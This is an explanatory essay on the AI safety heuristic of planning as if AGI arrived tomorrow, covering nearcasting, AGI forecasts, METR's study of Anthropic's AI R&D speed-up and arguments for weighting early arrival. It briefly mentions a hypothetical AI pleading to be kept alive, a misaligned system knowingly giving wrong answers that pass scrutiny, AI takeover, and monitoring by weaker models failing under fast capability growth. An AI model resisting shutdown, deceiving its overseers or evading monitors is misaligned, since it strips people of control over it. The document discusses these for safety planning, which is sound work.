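# Planning as if AGI Arrived Tomorrow: The Heuristic and What It Means for AI Safety Work Now

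## What does it mean to plan as if AGI arrived tomorrow?

Planning as if AGI arrived tomorrow is a rule of thumb in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Someone who follows the rule supposes that AGI exists now, or will very soon, and asks what researchers, companies and governments would need to do. They don't have to expect AGI to arrive overnight. People use the rule in different ways. Some imagine an emergency with only hours to act, some ask whether today's safeguards would hold, and others want to move money and researchers towards preparing for the possibility that AGI comes early.

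### The terms

The date of AGI's arrival can depend on how AGI is defined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the safety plan of the AI company Google DeepMind, defines it as a system at least as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under a looser definition, such as human-level performance at most cognitive work, AGI would arrive sooner, perhaps much sooner.

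Some writers avoid the problem by talking about transformative AI, which they define by its effects. They mean AI able to change civilisation on a large scale, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. A system that could do scientific research brilliantly but little else might be transformative without being AGI. The difference usually doesn't matter for planning, because either way the worry is that the capability will arrive before people have prepared for it.

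A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain, but find it plausible that developers will build powerful systems by 2030. "Short timelines" now usually means arrival within about five years, though a decade ago people in the field could call twenty years soon.

What happens after AGI arrives matters as much as when it arrives. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of AI researchers. If they do it well, they produce better AI systems, and more of them for the same money, and those systems do still more research. Shah and colleagues plan for this feedback loop because it could leave people very little calendar time to notice a problem and respond. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) records a call from an international group of scientists for a red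 line that would bar AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Nobody has yet settled what would count as meaningful approval.

The takeoff is the period of rapid capability growth that might follow AGI's arrival. An appendix to Holden Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) describes possible speeds ranging from a few weeks, at the extreme, to a slow transition with widely accepted warning signs more than a decade before any point of no return. In a slow takeoff, people could still develop much of what they lacked when AGI arrived, while in a fast one they would have to make do with what they had.

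Finally, misalignment is the failure that most of this planning aims to prevent. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. The most extreme case is takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from people.

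### Supposing and believing

A mother who writes a will asks what would happen to her children if she died tonight. She doesn't expect to die tonight, and she keeps paying into her pension. The question helps her notice specific gaps, such as not having named a guardian, that are easy to overlook when death could come at any time in the next fifty years. Assuming she will die tonight would do harm only if she let it guide her other decisions, for example by emptying her savings account.

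"Plan as if AGI arrived tomorrow" is meant to be a supposition, which a person can adopt while putting the chance of AGI this year at one in a hundred. Pointing out that AGI will almost certainly not arrive tomorrow therefore doesn't refute it. A better objection would be that the supposition directs attention to the wrong gaps in preparation, or that people who plan on it for long enough start to believe it.

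The rule can mean three things, and how good it is depends on which one is meant. Read literally, it means people should prepare for an actual emergency in which someone has built AGI and they must decide what to do with the roughly 24 hours that remain.

In the readiness test, a planner sets aside how much time remains and asks whether today's safeguards, plans and institutions would produce an acceptable outcome if AGI arrived now. The planner then lists what is missing, and may have years to supply it.

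Early weighting means giving scenarios in which AGI comes soon a larger share of effort than their probability alone would justify. For example, a funder who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within three years is weighting early if they spend 30% of their budget on work that would be useful only in that case. The usual reason is leverage, the idea that the same effort improves the outcome more when others have little time to contribute.

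### Earlier versions of the question

Both the readiness test and early weighting are older than the current generation of AI systems. Cotton-Barratt (2015) clearly stated the case for early weighting in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, and suspected that the AI safety field was neglecting early arrival because it looked so improbable. The paper partly qualifies Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which gives a reason to hold some labour back, because it is hard to tell far in advance which work will matter.

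The readiness test appears almost word for word in a 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano asked where people would stand if they had "prosaic" AGI tomorrow, meaning AGI that developers reach by scaling up and refining known techniques, without any deep new idea about how intelligence works. He answered that engineers could already write a program that might, with enough computing power and tuning, become superhuman at pursuing a measurable reward, but nobody could write one that would make such a system pursue what people actually want. Several alignment proposals existed, but all of them were research projects of unknown length. Christiano thought things would probably turn out all right anyway, but that the chance they would not was unreasonably high.

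The essay also answers the objection that researchers can wait to work on alignment until AGI is closer. If AGI may well grow out of existing methods, Christiano argued, then researchers may already know roughly what it will look like, and being unable to do useful work on it now is itself a bad sign. This is still one of the better reasons to run the readiness test. It assumes that the AGI in the thought experiment resembles the AGI developers will build, which looks much more likely today than it did in 2016. Christiano also made a rough guess that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if powerful AI came within fifteen years than if it came later, so the essay already combined the case for working on existing methods with the case for prioritizing short timelines.

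A year later, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered a similar question about organisations, after a researcher asked what a good AGI project would look like. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017) sets out six requirements, with grades for each: trustworthy command, the ability to keep research closed, strong operational security, a credible commitment to the common good, a deep expectation that alignment will be hard, and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals. A project earns the lowest security grade if strangers cannot wander through the building, and its security is adequate only if a major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort. Yudkowsky concluded that no existing project came close to being worth joining. Much of the detail rests on Yudkowsky's pessimistic picture, in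 which a leak to the wider world during the critical year would be fatal. Readers who doubt that picture will want lower thresholds, but they can still use the method of grading existing projects against what AGI's arrival would require.

By 2023 the test had reached a much wider group. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short consensus paper by two dozen academics, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that if advanced autonomous AI systems existed then, "we would not know how to make them safe" or how to test their safety properly. They added that even if the technical problems were solved, governments would lack the institutions to prevent misuse.

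### Nearcasting

Karnofsky, who was then directing grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, called this way of thinking "AI strategy nearcasting." *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes it as answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen very soon, or in a world otherwise much like the present one.

Karnofsky turned to this method because he thought advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, yet he could name few actions that were clearly good. Helping a careful developer get ahead looks wise if the main danger is that reckless people get the technology first. If the main danger is misalignment, the same help may speed up a race that leaves too little time for safety work. Deciding whether to help requires some idea of how hard alignment will be, which is difficult to judge for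 an unknown technology at an unknown date. Assuming a specific date and technology makes a provisional answer possible. On the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky described the method as starting with the situation that is easiest to picture and closest to today, then asking how that picture might be wrong.

Karnofsky's own nearcast shows how many assumptions are needed. It concerns an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year by training a model on many kinds of task and rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of. Nobody can say much about what goes on inside the model. Magma can hold a system back for six to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor overtaking it. Almost everything else stays as it was in 2022.

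Karnofsky expected three benefits from nearcasting. A nearcast gives people a starting point for asking what will be different by the time AI really arrives. It focuses on cases where AI arrives early, when thinking in advance should help most because there will be little time to think later. And people can repeat it every year or two to see which conclusions change. This is weak feedback, but people planning for a technology that doesn't exist yet can get hardly any other kind.

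Karnofsky also acknowledged that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected parts of any nearcast to look silly in hindsight. Putting transformative AI a year away in a world that has barely changed implies a very fast takeoff, faster than he expected. Nearcasters will therefore tend to underrate anything a more gradual takeoff would provide, such as experience with weaker systems or public alarm.

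Karnofsky modelled the name "nearcasting" on "nowcasting", the practice of estimating, for example, who would win an election if voters went to the polls today. One reader objected that nowcasting in politics and meteorology has a record of success and regular feedback, while nearcasting has neither, so the name makes it seem more credible than it is. The reader proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection has some merit, because nobody can check a nearcast against an outcome within days. A nearcast is best used to find gaps, and is no more a prediction than the will-writer's supposition of dying tonight.

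The idea closest to a usable test is "anytime alignment", from Karnofsky's appendix of research questions. The writer sets out the literal steps that a developer would take if it suddenly became clear that today's techniques could produce transformative AI within a few months, then estimates the probability of catastrophe under that plan and invites others to dispute the estimate. Shah and colleagues use "anytime" for a related aim, a set of protections that a developer could put in place quickly if necessary. They therefore favour methods that fit the way models are trained now, even with some rough edges, over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a later post that presses AI companies for something better, calls Karnofsky's 2022 list insufficient for the stakes, but acknowledges that he never meant it as a complete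 plan.

### The 24-hour emergency

None of this work involves preparing for a single day, and Karnofsky thought that even imagining transformative AI "today" was a bit much. But in 2022 a user of LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk, asked for a contingency plan in exactly those terms.

In the scenario, a senior AI researcher calls the reader in a panic at 1:27 in the morning. Working alone, she has built an AI about as intelligent as she is. It has passed every test she could think of and has pleaded with her to keep it alive. She has a copy on her laptop, and the logs and method are on an offline company server that the chief executive will open the next afternoon. The chief executive cares little about catastrophic risk and will run a larger, probably misaligned version within 24 hours. The reader has nobody better qualified to pass the call to.

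Most replies amounted to not running the system. Commenters suggested switching it off, deleting every copy, destroying the hardware, or persuading the chief executive that it was only a bad chatbot. One proposed a bargain in which humans would help the AI begin expanding into space ten minutes sooner and it would spare the Earth in return. That commenter later decided that the necessary conditions were unlikely to all hold at once.

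The most substantial reply set these options aside and asked what alignment work could fit into a day. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method at the time, would take too long because it needs either many labelled examples or a second model trained to imitate human ratings. The commenter proposed a shortcut. An operator prompts the system for an answer consistent with human values and criticizes it in ordinary language. The system writes several revisions, the operator picks the one that best fits the criticism, the model trains on it, and the cycle repeats. A good developer might have this running within an hour, and researchers had used a similar procedure to improve the language model GPT-3 at writing summaries with only about 100 examples of feedback. The method's great weakness was that nobody had tried it for alignment. The idea is ingenious but not at all reassuring,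 because the operator would have to judge the values of a system about to become smarter than the operator after only a few hours of conversation.

The person who posed the question then asked whether such emergency measures deserved research in their own right. Another commenter thought this research had virtually no value and gave three reasons.

A known window of about 24 hours is extremely unlikely. A developer might switch on a dangerous system with no warning to anyone who could act, or might have solved alignment beforehand. If there is a warning, it will more probably be a research result or a piece of intelligence that shortens the best estimate to some months or a few years.

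Even if a one-day warning were as likely as a longer one, people could do far less with it. The lower probability and the smaller benefit multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a one-day window is one in 1,000 and the chance of a window of about a year is one in ten. Suppose also that preparation raises the chance of a good outcome by a tenth of a percentage point in the one-day case and by one point in the year-long case. Preparing for the longer window is then worth 1,000 times as much. If the two windows were equally likely, it would still be worth ten times as much.

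The commenter's last reason was that general alignment research may happen to produce something that works at short notice, but people who plan only for the final day are unlikely to stumble on long-term solutions. They will also rule out whole categories of action, such as regulation.

The first two reasons seem to me decisive, and the third is weaker than it looks.

The researcher who proposed language feedback planned to pursue it anyway, as a possible improvement on the standard method, and pointed out that developers are more likely to use safety techniques that are simple to apply. The same commenter saw a danger in this, because a quick, poor technique may seem good enough and keep developers from adopting a slower, better one. Some fast measures are also clearly useful outside the 24-hour scenario. A company that has decided in advance who may halt a training run, and has checked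 that the halt works, is better off whether it has a day's warning or a year's.

However, such measures work in a day only because somebody spent months preparing them, and a planner would find out they were missing by running the readiness test, without any countdown. So the literal reading fails as a guide to what people should work on.

These objections don't apply to the other two readings. The readiness test doesn't depend on any warning period, and early weighting concerns timelines of years, which is long enough for research and legislation to matter. Each reading needs its own defence, because a planner can accept one and reject the other. For example, someone might conclude that the world is badly unprepared for AGI and still put most resources into later scenarios, because they think nothing done now could make the early ones go well.

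## How soon do forecasters expect AGI, and how far do they disagree?

Early weighting requires a probability that AGI will arrive soon, and forecasters give very different ones. As of December 2026, several well-informed people think AI systems will probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord has a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred. Part of this gap comes from disagreement about evidence. The most disputed piece is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company Anthropic by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The gap also exists partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

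### What the forecasters are dating

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, has the most explicit definitions. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group says an Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, reached when the company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is the closest match to AGI in the usual sense. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher without having AGI, though most people in the debate expect the first to lead soon to the second.

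In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group adopted this assumption only in August, after noticing that some members were assuming the opposite of what its published materials implied. Allowing for the possibility that governments or companies hold AI back would lower the figures.

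The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts a looser milestone, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. According to Digg, in November he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

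That month, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years, and on a podcast, by Mowshowitz's account, he described a potential takeover within six to twelve months. Takeover depends on the systems being misaligned as well as powerful, so someone could agree with Legg about capabilities and completely reject Christiano's warning.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he defined the phrase precisely enough to test the prediction and gave it a probability of about 6%. His estimate predates METR's study and covers a period that is now almost over, so it is of little use for judging the rest of 2027.

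| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | High risk within three years |
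| Greenblatt | Before METR's study | Powerful AI | About 6% by early 2027 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval 3–100 years |

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

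METR's researchers examined whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or a language model can grade, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They considered the estimate highly uncertain and wrote that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

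The main support in the public version is Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of past progress in one. Other defensible ways of calculating the figure give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

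METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times reported in Anthropic's own documentation for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, looking only at public releases, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

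METR's researchers guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. They were confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious other explanation. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues draw from the report. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires people to become considerably more than 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and working faster doesn't give them more of it.

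Anthropic's employees report larger gains. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed on a task doesn't carry over to a whole company. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. It doesn't yet make the most important contributions by itself, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

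METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the study. In it, METR's researchers agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Based on the study, she thought Anthropic had already passed the level of "dramatic acceleration" that its safety policy describes.

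### From twice as fast to superintelligence within a year

Mowshowitz wrote that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement, less than a year away. Others have repeated the "within a year" claim without the word "naive". METR's researchers did not make this forecast, and it follows from their findings only if several further assumptions hold.

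If a forecaster thought a milestone was four years away at the old pace, a steady doubling of that pace would put it two years away. For it to arrive within one year, progress would have to average four times the old pace over that year, which would take strong further acceleration, unless the milestone was closer than the forecaster thought.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast depends partly on AI systems having less progress left to make. They think these systems mainly lack research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, and that the best models are already near the level of an ordinary human researcher at this. If the recent trend continues without further acceleration, they project a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Other simple methods give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues therefore disagree with sceptics as much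 about how much progress is left as about how fast it will come.

Their most dramatic result comes from running their full simulation many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date in those runs is February 2027, two months from now. Very few runs fit, though. Three months earlier, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed by November, even under the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive author. The remaining runs are therefore the ones with the most explosive progress, and they are the wrong ones to keep if METR's estimate is somewhat too high. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the date later.

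In a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which better software alone, with no extra chips, is enough to keep progress accelerating. METR's researchers saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop capabilities improving over the next 12 months. But they said their picture of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and they weren't confident in it.

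### What outsiders cannot check

As a condition of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The public therefore has the benchmark analysis and METR's word that more evidence supports its case. Most of the analysis of bottlenecks is missing, which matters because the fastest forecasts depend on there being no bottlenecks.

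Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The concern about competitors is reasonable, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to decide how much to rely on the result.

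The critics' example of what redaction can do comes from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of the same report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. Nothing in the public statement was false, but it would have left readers with a noticeably lower number.

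METR's team also disagreed among themselves, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. All this justifies a wider interval around the doubling than a fully open study would need, and the missing evidence could raise or lower the estimate.

### Benchmarks and messy work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam questions a measure that many forecasts build on, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the trend continues, AI systems should next year be completing alone tasks that take people years. Naam compared this trend with data OpenAI and Google have released on AI's performance in their internal work, and found that real tasks are messier and the horizons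 much shorter. The gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

Naam attributes the gap to the choice of benchmark tasks. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and these are tidier than most of what researchers and engineers do. METR's researchers raised the same problem about their own study, which covers well-specified tasks and may therefore overstate the real improvement.

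In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have a 50% reliability horizon of years to decades on software engineering work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, he expected a horizon of only hours or days. Depending on which figure is chosen, the same forecast could be used to argue for either imminent superintelligence or a long wait.

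Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to read benchmark trends as forecasts of what AI can do unsupervised inside a company, but it is weaker evidence against METR's main finding. His data come only from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, and time horizons can still grow fast even if they grow more slowly than in a very aggressive scenario. An AI system that is poor at long, vague projects may also speed up research a great deal when a person gives it the clearly defined parts. Naam's data do cast doubt on the last step, from assisting researchers to replacing them, which the shortest timelines require to happen soon.

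### How often the dates have moved

In December 2024, the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By February 2026 it had moved to the end of 2029, and in November 2026 it moved back to the end of 2027. Someone who adjusted their work to each forecast would have changed plans twice in two years and ended up with roughly the original plan.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved later and then earlier again. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model, in large part because the authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before automating it fully. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026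 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR reported the kind of early speed-up that the December model had revised down, and Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher dropped from about 2030 to 2027.

For the August update, the group dated the Automated Coder separately from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. The dates came out close together, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group noted that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. The group also judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed of *AI 2027*. By November its members thought AI's contribution to progress was five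 months ahead of that scenario.

Mowshowitz thought many of November's revisions came from people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and he worried that some were now overshooting. Within a single comment on the forum version of the spring update, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one commenter placed their forecast between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at their numbers more carefully and moved to slightly longer timelines. They conceded that their views weren't very stable on reflection.

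### Why a range of years fits the evidence better

A forecaster who learns something should change their mind, so movement alone is no disgrace. The trouble comes when somebody reports a single year, because a median can jump by two years on modest evidence. The group's simplest model of coding automation shows why. It starts from the present speed-up *u* that AI gives to programmers and supposes that the excess over no speed-up, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months. If full automation corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, the time remaining is

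*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at full automation. Reaching full automation would then take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts it in spring 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction, suggest a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would move the date to late 2027. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, full automation would take almost nine doublings and arrive in spring 2030. These dates span two and a half years, and all assume smooth exponential growth. The later dates would move much later if growth slows because research taste improves slowly or good training data run short, and the earlier ones would move closer if automation speeds up further automation.

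The AI Futures Project's forecasters widen their model's estimates by hand. In August the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

Ord's distribution is much wider, and Jurkovic's shifts from 2027 to 2029 and back fit easily inside it. It still implies about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, if the interval leaves equal probability on either side. If the early part of the distribution also follows a log-normal curve, as is usual for such forecasts, the chance is about 5% within two years and 1% within one.

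One rough way to combine the two camps is to give Ord and the AI Futures Project equal weight. Ord's 1% and the group's 35–65% for the period up to the end of 2027 average about 18–33%. Over three years the average is at least 22–38%, and probably higher, because the group's figures stop at the end of 2027. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the two forecasts concern somewhat different milestones. Accounting for the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which several forecasters called for in response to METR's study, would also lower the numbers. Doubling the weight on Ord still gives more than 10% for the next thirteen months.

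## Why might early arrival deserve more weight than its probability?

A funder deciding how much to spend on early arrival needs to know how likely it is and how much good the money would do if it happened. People who argue for early weighting multiply the two:

weight of a scenario = probability × leverage

To compare several scenarios, a planner multiplies each probability *p* by its leverage *L* and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to one:

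*w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / (*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …)

A scenario's weight in planning depends on its probability and on how much effort helps there relative to other scenarios. If early arrival has a 10% chance, and effort does three times as much good there as in the other 90% of cases, the early scenario scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the rest scores 0.9. Early arrival therefore gets a quarter of the weight. Its probability is still 10%, so it would be a mistake to quote the 25% as a forecast.

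Cotton-Barratt put numbers into a version of this formula in 2015, taking "soon" to mean within twenty years and "later" to mean the fifty years after that. The numbers were guesses by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guess was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They also thought that work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as well aimed if AI came early, and that the late problem would end up with ten times as many hours spent on it. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success grows with the logarithm of those hours, so an extra hour does a tenth as much good on a problem that gets ten times the hours. Multiplying gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3, so an hour spent on early arrival was worth about three hours spent on late arrival.

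An alternative calculation in the same paper allowed for work that draws in more people later. It compared the effort each problem had received so far, which was about three times as much for the late one. The value of early work relative to late work is then 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, which makes the late work about one and a half times as valuable. The inputs were also guesses that varied widely. The first calculation gives about 0.12 with the lowest figure for every input and about 150 with the highest. Early arrival could therefore deserve extra weight, but the formula doesn't settle whether it does.

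### Greenblatt's case for higher leverage

Most of the argument since then has been about why effort should count for more if AGI comes soon. Toby Ord argued that experts disagree so widely that people should plan across a broad range of dates. In a reply in spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt accepted much of this but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, which fits with his telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected it around 2030 or 2031. His case therefore doesn't depend on believing that AGI is a few months away.

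Greenblatt's most familiar reason is that safety work is more neglected if AGI arrives early. If it arrives in two years, only the people who work on safety during those years can help, and most governments won't be among them. If it takes ten years, there will be five times as much working time even if nobody new joins, and the field will probably grow as well. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that disputes the general case for early weighting, puts past growth of the effective altruism movement, which supplied many of the field's early staff and donors, at 10–25% a year. At 25%, ten years would contain about fifteen times as much work as two. If returns are logarithmic, an extra hour of work would then be worth about fifteen times as much in the two-year case.

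The gap narrows if the planner also counts the work researchers have already done. If that work amounts to three years at today's pace, the ratio falls to about 2.6 without growth and about 7 with growth of 25% a year. These multipliers are still large, but they depend heavily on how the planner counts past work, which nobody has a good way to measure.

Neglect also depends on what everyone else is doing. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord grants that work on short timelines is more neglected and more concrete. He thinks some of his friends and colleagues in AI safety focus too much on short timelines, but that governments make the bigger mistake by giving early arrival far too little attention. The argument from neglect should therefore carry more weight for a civil servant than for a safety researcher, who may already work among people preparing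 for 2028.

Work on near-term AGI is also easier to target. If AGI comes soon, people already know roughly which companies will build it, how they will train it and who will govern the countries where they operate. According to Forethought, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be responsible. Forethought sees a substantial chance that China is ahead in 2035, and considers the US and China about equally likely to lead in 2045. A safety technique designed for today's language models, or a good relationship with today's officials, could be of little use by then. Ord described this problem in 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calling it nearsightedness.

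The Oxford researchers gave better aim a factor of only 1.5, compared with ten for the amount of work. Aim probably matters more now than it did in 2015, when nobody knew which methods would produce AGI even if it came early. Someone preparing for 2028 can test ideas on systems that are probably closely related to AGI.

Greenblatt also thinks short timelines are riskier, and that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier cases. One reason for the added risk is that many proposed safeguards use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones or help train them. These methods work less well if capabilities rise quickly, as they may if AGI comes soon. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenblatt said the safety community had concentrated too much on overly optimistic cases, when much of the risk lies in desperate ones.

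If the overall chance of catastrophe is fairly low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival. Oscar Delaney calls this reason for giving early arrival more weight "firefighting" in *What timelines to act on*. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 15% chance of arriving before 2029, a 45% chance of arriving between 2029 and 2036, and a 40% chance of arriving later. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30%, 10% and 5% in those three cases. The total risk is then 11%, and about two-fifths of it comes from arrival before 2029.

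But people can't always do much to improve a dangerous scenario. On a common model, effort shifts the odds of disaster by a fixed factor. A small push then changes the probability most when the risk is near 50%, and about a fifth as much when the risk is 95%. Someone who thinks early arrival carries a 30% risk and late arrival 10% should weight early arrival more heavily on these grounds. Someone who thinks the early risk is 95% and the late risk 10% should do the opposite, because effort changes the probability even less when the risk is 95% than when it is 10%. Greenblatt said this reason was sensitive to his views on risk and on which kinds of work have the most leverage. Of the reasons for giving early arrival extra weight, this one is the most likely to favor early arrival for some readers and late arrival for others.

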